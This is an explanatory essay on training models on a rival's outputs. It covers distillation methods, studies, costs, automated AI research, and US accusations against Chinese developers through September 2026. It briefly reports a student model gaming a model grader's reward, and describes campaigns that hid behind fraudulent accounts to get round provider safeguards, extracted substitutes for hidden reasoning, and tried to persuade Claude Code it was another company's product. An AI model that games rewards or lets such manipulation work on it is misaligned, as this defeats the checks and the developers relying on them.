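# Distilling rival models as a way for trailing developers to gain automated AI research

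## What does it mean to distil a rival's model, and why might it matter for automated AI research?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A developer can also distil a model that a competitor sells, usually against the competitor's terms, and so gain some of that model's abilities without repeating the work behind them. US companies and agencies say Chinese developers have done this on a very large scale, but the accused developers and Beijing dispute much of that account. Distilling a rival's model matters more now that the leading developers use their best models to help build the next ones.

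A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to a request. Training adjusts these numbers in two broad stages. In pre-training, which is long and expensive, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text and so acquires a general command of language, facts and code. In post-training, the developer uses far less material, chosen far more carefully, to teach particular skills and behaviour, such as answering a question instead of continuing it. The boundary between the stages is blurry in practice, but distillation mostly belongs to post-training.

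Distillation trains the student on pairs, each consisting of a request and the teacher's reply to it. Suppose a developer wants a student that is better at finding bugs in code. It sends the teacher a short program that averages a list of numbers, and asks why the program sometimes crashes. The teacher replies that the program divides by the length of the list, that an empty list has length zero, and that a check on the first line would prevent the crash. The developer stores the request and reply together, then trains the student to produce something close to that reply when given that request. A single pair has almost no effect, but many thousands of varied pairs can change how the student handles faulty code that wasn't in its training data.

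The reply in this example includes the steps that lead to the answer. Many recent models write out such steps at length before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. The trace makes better training material than the answer alone, since the student learns from the steps as well as the answer. Providers now mostly hide the trace or show customers only a summary.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small project of this kind. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a reasoning model made by the US company OpenAI. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese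 company Alibaba. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run it and continue training it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

### Copying your own model, copying a rival's, and stealing one

News coverage and political speeches use "distillation", "extraction" and "theft" almost interchangeably, and the mix-up matters because the copier ends up with different things.

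Nobody objects when a company distils its own model. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the US developer of the Claude models accuses three Chinese companies of copying them, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". A company also has better access to its own model than a rival does. It can read the full reasoning trace, look inside the teacher model, and ask as many questions as its computers can answer.

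A company that distils a competitor's model has only the replies from the competitor's service to work with. It pays for each exchange (one request and its reply, the unit in which providers count suspected copying), and it may have to disguise who it is. The legal position is unclear. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict the training of competing systems without permission, so a copier who ignores them at least breaks a contract. US officials say that covert distillation on an industrial scale can amount to theft of intellectual property. From here on, "distillation" means the unauthorised copying of a competitor's model, unless the context is plainly a company distilling its own model.

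Someone who steals a model's weights, whether by breaking into the network or as an employee with a storage drive, gets the model itself at full strength. The thief doesn't have to train anything, the owner cannot cut off access, and the stolen weights may include those of a model that was never on sale. A distiller instead trains a separate model, with its own weights, that learns some of what the teacher can do. According to The Straits Times, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system, but it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Good security against weight theft does little to stop distillers, because they get access to the model as customers.

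### Degrees of automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides this work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks across these phases and rated each one from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

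Three degrees of automation are enough for most purposes. Take a study of whether cleaner data would make a model better at mathematics. An AI that assists writes the filtering code a researcher asks for, and the researcher reviews it and decides what to do next. This covers levels 2 and 3 on Epoch AI's scale, where the AI speeds up parts of a task or does large chunks of it under close direction. An AI that leads, at level 4, is asked to find out whether cleaner data help. It filters the data, trains the test models and reports back, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. An AI that runs projects alone, at level 5, would also have thought of the question. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes that level as finding a problem, working out what it requires, and developing, testing and deploying a solution with no human involved.

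Anthropic placed itself on this scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or above, and Claude ran none of the measured work alone.

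These numbers are uncertain. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude models were therefore grading Claude's own work, on a scale that its inventors at Epoch AI call quite subjective. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the steep rise since February is somewhat better evidence than the 26% itself, because a constant bias in the grader would distort the level more than the change.

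OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) This ratio doesn't measure how much work the agents produce, and they still need a good deal of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026)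 describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

By these accounts, both companies are somewhere between having AI assist with research and having AI lead it. Simple measures of how much this speeds them up are misleading. According to Anthropic figures reported by Fortune (2026) in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. This does not mean that Claude improved eight times faster. OpenAI also acknowledges that code output, though easy to count, is hard to interpret.

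The one outside check so far comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. It spent August to late October inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helped mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those guesses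 as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

The estimate has weaknesses. It rests on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, which could overstate the true improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

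Anthropic's own position has moved in the same direction. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company progresses at roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing as saying that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, personally thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

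### What copying would have to achieve

Suppose the doubling is real, but only the leader has it. A follower, meaning a developer whose best model trails those of the leading developers, starts six months behind. A year later, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one. The lag, the time between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it, has grown from six months to nine. The amount of work separating them has tripled, from half a year to a year and a half at the old pace.

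A one-off doubling would be milder than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic discusses this possibility in *When AI builds itself*, but says it has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable. If this did happen, each improved model would be a better researcher than the last. Tom's Hardware summarises Anthropic's scenario this way: available computing power almost entirely determines the pace of progress, and a self-improving model pulls ahead.

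All of this assumes that the ability to automate AI research stays with the developers that first achieve it. But leading developers sell access to many of their models, and customers can ask a model that can do research to do it for them. A trailing developer that collected enough of the output might train its own model to do the same, and so speed up its own research. The central question is therefore whether the ability spreads through the products that leading developers sell or stays with them. For distillation to spread it, four conditions would all have to hold.

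1. **The skill shows in the outputs.** A student can learn only from what the teacher writes. Code and analysis reach the page. A sense of which experiment deserves a month of computing time may not, and at OpenAI high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.
2. **The follower can obtain the outputs.** Providers hide reasoning traces and close suspicious accounts, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Developers also keep some internal models, which they use in-house and have not released, or have released only to selected users.
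3. **The student can learn the skill.** Training on good research plans might yield a model that makes good plans, or one that writes plans in the same style.
4. **The follower can afford to use it.** Research agents need computing power, both to run and to carry out the experiments they design. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work at any given time in August, according to Raj, and that was on one internal platform.

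Anthropic's behaviour offers a hint about the first of these, the visibility of the skill. The company sells Claude to the public, yet it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk handing others a roadmap. He also called the material commercially sensitive, and companies guard many secrets that turn out to be worth little. Still, Anthropic seems to believe that part of its speed comes from something customers cannot see.

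The conditions can also be met in part. A student model that learned only to match its teacher at writing and debugging experiments would still save a trailing developer's researchers a great deal of time. It would serve as an assistant, and the researchers would still choose the experiments themselves.

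## How is a model trained on another company's answers?

A distiller picks a skill, gathers prompts that require it, collects the teacher's replies, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. Outsiders know about these steps mostly from published research, in which developers distilled their own models and academics distilled commercial ones.

### From a skill to a trained student

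The distiller has to decide how much of the teacher to copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task, from broad imitation, which tries to copy everything the teacher can do. Broad imitation is much harder because the prompts have to cover an enormous range and the student still has to handle requests that none of them covered. The campaigns that US companies allege are somewhere in between. For example, Anthropic says the one it attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use.

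Prompts can come from existing collections. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources to build s1, a small reasoning model. More than half were mathematics problems from one public dataset, and the rest included questions from science olympiads and the probability section of Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams. Where no collection exists, a model can write the prompts. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten factual questions and their answers, then repeatedly showed five of them to OpenAI's ChatGPT and asked it for similar but distinct ones until they had 6,000 more.

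The distiller then sends each prompt to the teacher's service and stores the reply. Muennighoff's team used a Gemini model from Google that displayed its reasoning trace, so they could store the trace along with the answer. If the provider hides the trace, the distiller gets only the final answer and any explanation that comes with it. Asking for several replies to the same prompt costs more, but lets the distiller choose among them later.

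Filtering is easiest when the right answer is known. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes sampling several replies to each reasoning problem and keeping only the correct ones. When no simple rule could grade a reply, DeepSeek used another of its models to judge it against a reference answer. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other subjects.

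Muennighoff and colleagues used different filters. They removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen models, including the one they were about to train, could already answer. From the 24,496 questions left, they drew 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. They wanted the student to learn the process of working through a hard problem, and they did not require correct answers. Their grading model judged only 53.6% of the final set to be right.

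Training is the most conventional step. The distiller runs the pairs through the student model a few times and adjusts its weights after each batch. DeepSeek went through its 800,000 examples two or three times. Muennighoff's team needed 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts at a few tens of dollars. That figure excludes the cost of the replies and of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model the team started from.

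### Copying probabilities and copying text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. A student model can learn to match all of the teacher model's probabilities, or only the tokens the teacher drew.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave distillation its name, describes training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. Its experiments were on images and speech, where the model chooses among labels instead of tokens. In the paper's example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The ratio between these two probabilities carries information about which categories the classifier treats as similar, and a student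 that sees only the correct label doesn't get that information.

A model computes a raw score *z* for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature and normally equals 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that differences among the very unlikely options become large enough to learn from. The student then minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities *p* and its own probabilities *q*, summed over all options *a*:

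loss = −Σₐ *p*(*a*) log *q*(*a*)

The loss is smallest when the two distributions are identical.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set, and a large one made 67. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the small network's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

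A competitor can rarely do this. As Gudibande and colleagues point out, a commercial service hides the next-token probabilities from its customers. A distiller that has only the text trains the student to make that text as likely as possible. For a prompt *x* and a reply made up of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, it minimises:

loss = −Σᵢ log *q*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yᵢ₋₁*)

Each term in the loss is the negative log of the probability that the student assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. Pre-training uses the same objective on ordinary text.

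Suppose the teacher has written "the program divides by the" and, for the next word, gives "length" a probability of 0.90, "size" 0.08 and "count" 0.02. A student trained on these probabilities moves towards matching them, so it learns that "size" would also have been acceptable. If it is trained only on the word "length", it moves towards giving that word a probability of 1, as if "size" were a mistake.

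With enough text, the difference between training on sampled tokens and training on the teacher's full probabilities averages out. If the service samples from the teacher's unaltered probabilities, each token *a* is the target a fraction *p*(*a*) of the time. The average loss is then −Σₐ *p*(*a*) log *q*(*a*), the same loss the student would minimise with full access to those probabilities. But a distiller rarely sees many continuations of the same passage, so it works from one noisy sample at each point and needs more replies to learn the same thing. If the distiller also discards wrong answers, the student imitates a selection that is better than the teacher's average.

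### Training on the student's own attempts

With either objective as described so far, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike any of the teacher's examples. On-policy distillation, the subject of *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher then supplies the probabilities it would have given for the next token at every point in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

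For the program that crashes on an empty list, a student might write that the crash happens when the list "contains a zero". The teacher would give those words a low probability and "is empty" a high one, so the student gets a correction at the exact words it got wrong. A single grade at the end would show only that the answer contained a mistake, not where it was.

This method takes more access than buying replies. The distiller needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, and needs them repeatedly as the student changes. A company has that access to its own models, and anyone has it to an open-weight model. A customer who receives only text can use a cruder version by sending the teacher the student's attempts and asking for corrections or scores.

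Even full access doesn't guarantee that the method works, and researchers in 2026 have put considerable effort into studying its failures. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) studies them with public models and datasets, and *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where the method helps and where it hurts. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the gains come from the teacher or from the student improving itself. If most of the gain came from self-improvement, a trailing developer without access to its rival's probabilities would lose less than it seems.

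### Graders, task writers and demonstrators

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. Here the student answers a question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek's version compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the student towards the right answer and away from the wrong ones.

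A program can grade the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing two numbers. No such program exists for an essay or a research plan, but a strong model can grade those. Anthropic says that requests it attributes to DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, which made Claude part of another model's training. A distiller that collects grades isn't limited to copying what the teacher writes, since the student may find a good answer that the teacher would not have produced.

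A well-known weakness of model graders is that the student may learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task. When DeepSeek used its own grader, the reward kept rising while the student's results in competitive programming fell. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

Reinforcement learning also requires large numbers of tasks, each with a way to tell success from failure. Anthropic says that one aim of the campaigns it describes was to produce tens of thousands of such tasks. A rival's model could help create the tests for these tasks. DeepSeek used one of its own older models for this, after collecting 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish the test cases used to judge solutions. The model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then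 dropped any test that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest chose the ones that exposed known faulty solutions.

The student can also learn from records of the teacher working as an agent, which contain more than answers. Each record includes the instruction, each command the agent gave, the tool's response, and what the agent did next. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might run the tests, read an error message, open the file named in the message, change a line and run the tests again. The student trains on the teacher's choices, with the tool's responses as context, and the distiller uses the final test result to decide whether to keep the record.

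Such records can show how to recover from a failed step, which a single question and answer cannot. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were nearly all single exchanges, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may have limited the model in longer conversations. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributes to MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, both targeted tool use. A trailing developer that wants research agents would want these records most, because running an experiment is also a chain of commands and results.

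### What students pick up

Early results were discouraging. In 2023 several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and said the models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that other people had shared or published. They collected tens of thousands of these conversations and varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

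About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before, and sometimes worse. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. One student's explanation of a standard machine-learning method looked just like ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

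The same study contained a success. Gudibande and colleagues also trained a student only on the 6,000 synthetic factual questions, and its accuracy on that kind of question quickly approached ChatGPT's. They concluded that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying the whole model, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. (A base model is the product of pre-training, before any post-training.)

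Two years later DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models released by Alibaba and the US company Meta, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It trained them on the 800,000 filtered examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
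|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers on competition mathematics, doctoral-level science questions and programming problems. All these models are now old, but the comparison between training methods is still useful. Training on R1's answers closed most of the gap between the 32-billion-parameter model and R1, and the resulting model scored well above one of the same size that learned through its own trial and error.

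The transfer is uneven. The smallest student model beat GPT-4o by a wide margin at mathematics but trailed it just as clearly in science and programming. Learning to work carefully, step by step, helps a lot in a mathematics competition, but it doesn't supply facts about chemistry that a tiny model has no room to store.

DeepSeek's result doesn't mean that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning. R1 got its ability from expensive reinforcement learning on a model of more than 600 billion parameters, and that training had to happen before other models could imitate it. DeepSeek was also copying its own model, with full access to the reasoning traces, so a developer distilling a closed model should expect weaker results.

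Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student on only 1,000 Gemini traces, which raised its score on the same mathematics test from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when they also made the model reason longer by appending the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The teacher scored 60.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so training added seven correct answers, and the student's best score was one problem short of the teacher's.

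Their choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the quantity. Training on 1,000 random examples gave a score of 36.7%. Training on the full set of 59,000 gave 53.3%, statistically indistinguishable from the score with the chosen 1,000, but took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. The extra gain from longer reasoning is harder to attribute to the teacher. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning whether or not a model has been distilled, mainly because cutting the reasoning short makes any model worse.

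Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples did so much because the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, so the examples only activated an ability it had. This would also explain why tens of thousands of conversations did so little in 2023, when base models were much weaker and had less to activate. But the two studies differ in other ways. The later one used long reasoning traces and focused on problems with checkable answers, which makes it closer to the local imitation that already worked in 2023. If the activation theory is right, a trailing developer can't make up for a poor base model through distillation.

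In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that they could predict a student's error at next-token prediction from its size, the amount of text used in distillation, and the teacher's own error. Two teachers with the same error therefore produce equally good students, other things being equal, even if one is a large model with little training and the other a small model with a lot.

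Improving the teacher improves the student only up to a point. Once the teacher is too capable for the student to imitate well, further improvements in the teacher make the student worse, an effect Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. They also found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or computing power, and that this amount is greater for larger students. Beyond it, a student trained on ordinary text does at least as well.

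These experiments gave the students the teacher's full probabilities and used distillation for pre-training, so the formula does not directly apply to post-training on purchased text. The capacity gap probably matters there too. A follower that wants to learn from the strongest model on sale may need a large student, which is expensive to pre-train.

### How a student can pass its teacher

One way for a distiller to train a student that outperforms its teacher is to keep only the teacher's correct answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the competition problems on a typical single attempt. When DeepSeek let it try each problem 64 times, it solved 90.0% of them at least once. A distiller that can recognise the right answers can therefore build a training set that covers more problems than the teacher reliably solves. This works only where somebody can check the answers, which is easy in mathematics and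 hard in research planning.

A developer can also train the student further with reinforcement learning after it has learned to imitate the other model's answers. DeepSeek skipped this step with its students but expected that it could improve them substantially.

The student may also start out stronger than the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students that ended up with lower error than their teachers, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) pursues the same idea with on-policy training. A rival's cheaper model could therefore still be a useful teacher for a trailing developer with a capable base model.

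In the main results from DeepSeek and from Muennighoff's team, though, the students scored below their teachers on the mathematics test. Even a student that beat its teacher on one test might still be weaker overall. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### A worked example of the cost

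Suppose a distiller collects 28.8 million exchanges, a figure taken from the accusations that the next section examines. Assume that each reply is 5,000 tokens long and that the service charges $25 per million tokens of output:

28.8 million × 5,000 = 144 billion tokens

144,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $3.6 million

The length of 5,000 tokens per reply is an assumption. It is plausible for reasoning data, since DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, but other kinds of exchange could be much shorter or longer. At 1,000 tokens per reply the bill would be $720,000, and at 20,000 it would be $14.4 million. The calculation also excludes the charge for prompts, any discounts, and replies that the distiller pays for and then throws away.

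A set of 144 billion tokens is small for pre-training but very large for post-training. Pre-training corpora run to trillions of tokens, and one of ten trillion would be about 70 times as large. DeepSeek's whole set of examples for its student models comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, a thirtieth as much. The largest set that Gudibande and colleagues tried in 2023 was 150 million tokens, roughly a thousandth as much. They had argued that broad imitation would need a diverse dataset much closer in size to a pre-training corpus, so their negative result is weak evidence about what a campaign of this size could achieve.

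DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1's training at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding the base model, which it already had. The replies, at $3.6 million, would cost about twelve times as much. R1 dates from early 2025, and leading developers may now spend far more on this stage of training. Even so, a distiller paying that much for replies is probably not doing it mainly to save computing time. The replies give it worked examples of skills it may not yet know how to train on its own.

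## Who has been accused of copying whom, and how good is the evidence?

US companies have good grounds for thinking that Chinese developers collected very large amounts of output from US models. Claims that a particular US model helped train a particular Chinese one are weaker, and some don't fit the models' release dates. Nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers, who have described their conclusions and some of their methods but have not published the underlying records.

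### From DeepSeek to Alibaba, January 2025 to June 2026

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within days OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation. According to The Decoder, security staff at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed in autumn 2024 that accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek were pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The two companies investigated and blocked the accounts. The title of Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* suggests that some of the reaction was unsympathetic. OpenAI was itself fighting lawsuits over the text it had trained on.

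DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 might have picked up some ability indirectly. Peer review left the question open, because referees can judge whether a method could plausibly produce the reported results but can't search a company's training data.

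Three US companies reported attempts to copy their models in February 2026. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling US models and was using intermediaries to hide where its requests came from. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. On 23 February Anthropic said three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

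DeepSeek's share was small, but its requests were well targeted. Anthropic says some of them asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would give DeepSeek a substitute for the hidden reasoning trace. Others asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

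On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, alleging a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges, about 1.7 times the total for the three campaigns it had alleged in February.

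### Kimi K3, July 2026

On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only those companies' flagship models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Users soon shared a screenshot of a K3 response that gave the model's name as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that a significant share of them did the same.

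Moonshot responded on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled replica of an existing model and that its jump in performance came mainly from original architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议：并非蒸馏复刻现有模型* (李, 2026) lists the three techniques he credited. One is a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, which he said made training on 20 trillion tokens of text as effective as training on 40 trillion. The others are a more efficient way to handle very long inputs and a better way to pass information between the model's layers.

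Even if Huang is right about all three techniques, Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Claude's answers. The techniques concern how efficiently a model trains and runs, while distillation mostly supplies material for post-training. However, Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and attacked K3 for undercutting the returns on leading models, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

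On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. According to CyberScoop, he wrote on X that the company had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said it had used restricted Nvidia servers, some of them in Thailand. He cited information held by the US government. Antena 3 CNN's Romanian version of a CNN article reports that Anthropic joined US officials in accusing Moonshot again, and that Moonshot denied it.

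OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that week that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers outside the dispute pointed to the lack of evidence and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

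Beijing had already called US companies' complaints groundless. On 23 July, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian attributed China's progress to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and objected to politicising trade and technology. In the exchange reported in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026), he did not address whether Moonshot had copied Fable.

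Chinese officials engaged more directly in private when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with regulators in Chengdu that month, according to Reuters' reporting in The Straits Times. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Both governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. Kratsios defended its use for making smaller, more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The governments disagree about whether Chinese companies have used it covertly to take what they had no right to.

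Copying may also go the other way. One US company reportedly used outputs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can generate answers privately. Moonshot could not count those exchanges from customer accounts.

### The disclosures of September 2026

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They issued their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), on 8 September, according to MeriTalk. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy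 and recommend, among other measures, that US developers alter their replies to suspected copiers.

The advisory's accusations are unusually specific about which company distilled which model. The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Fable 5 to train K3. They say MiniMax used prompts to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product. According to CyberInsider, they also say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

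Anthropic published its own, much longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the same month. It accuses seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the table below also gives a rough daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the average assumes that the count covers all of May, June and July.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
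|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none given | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
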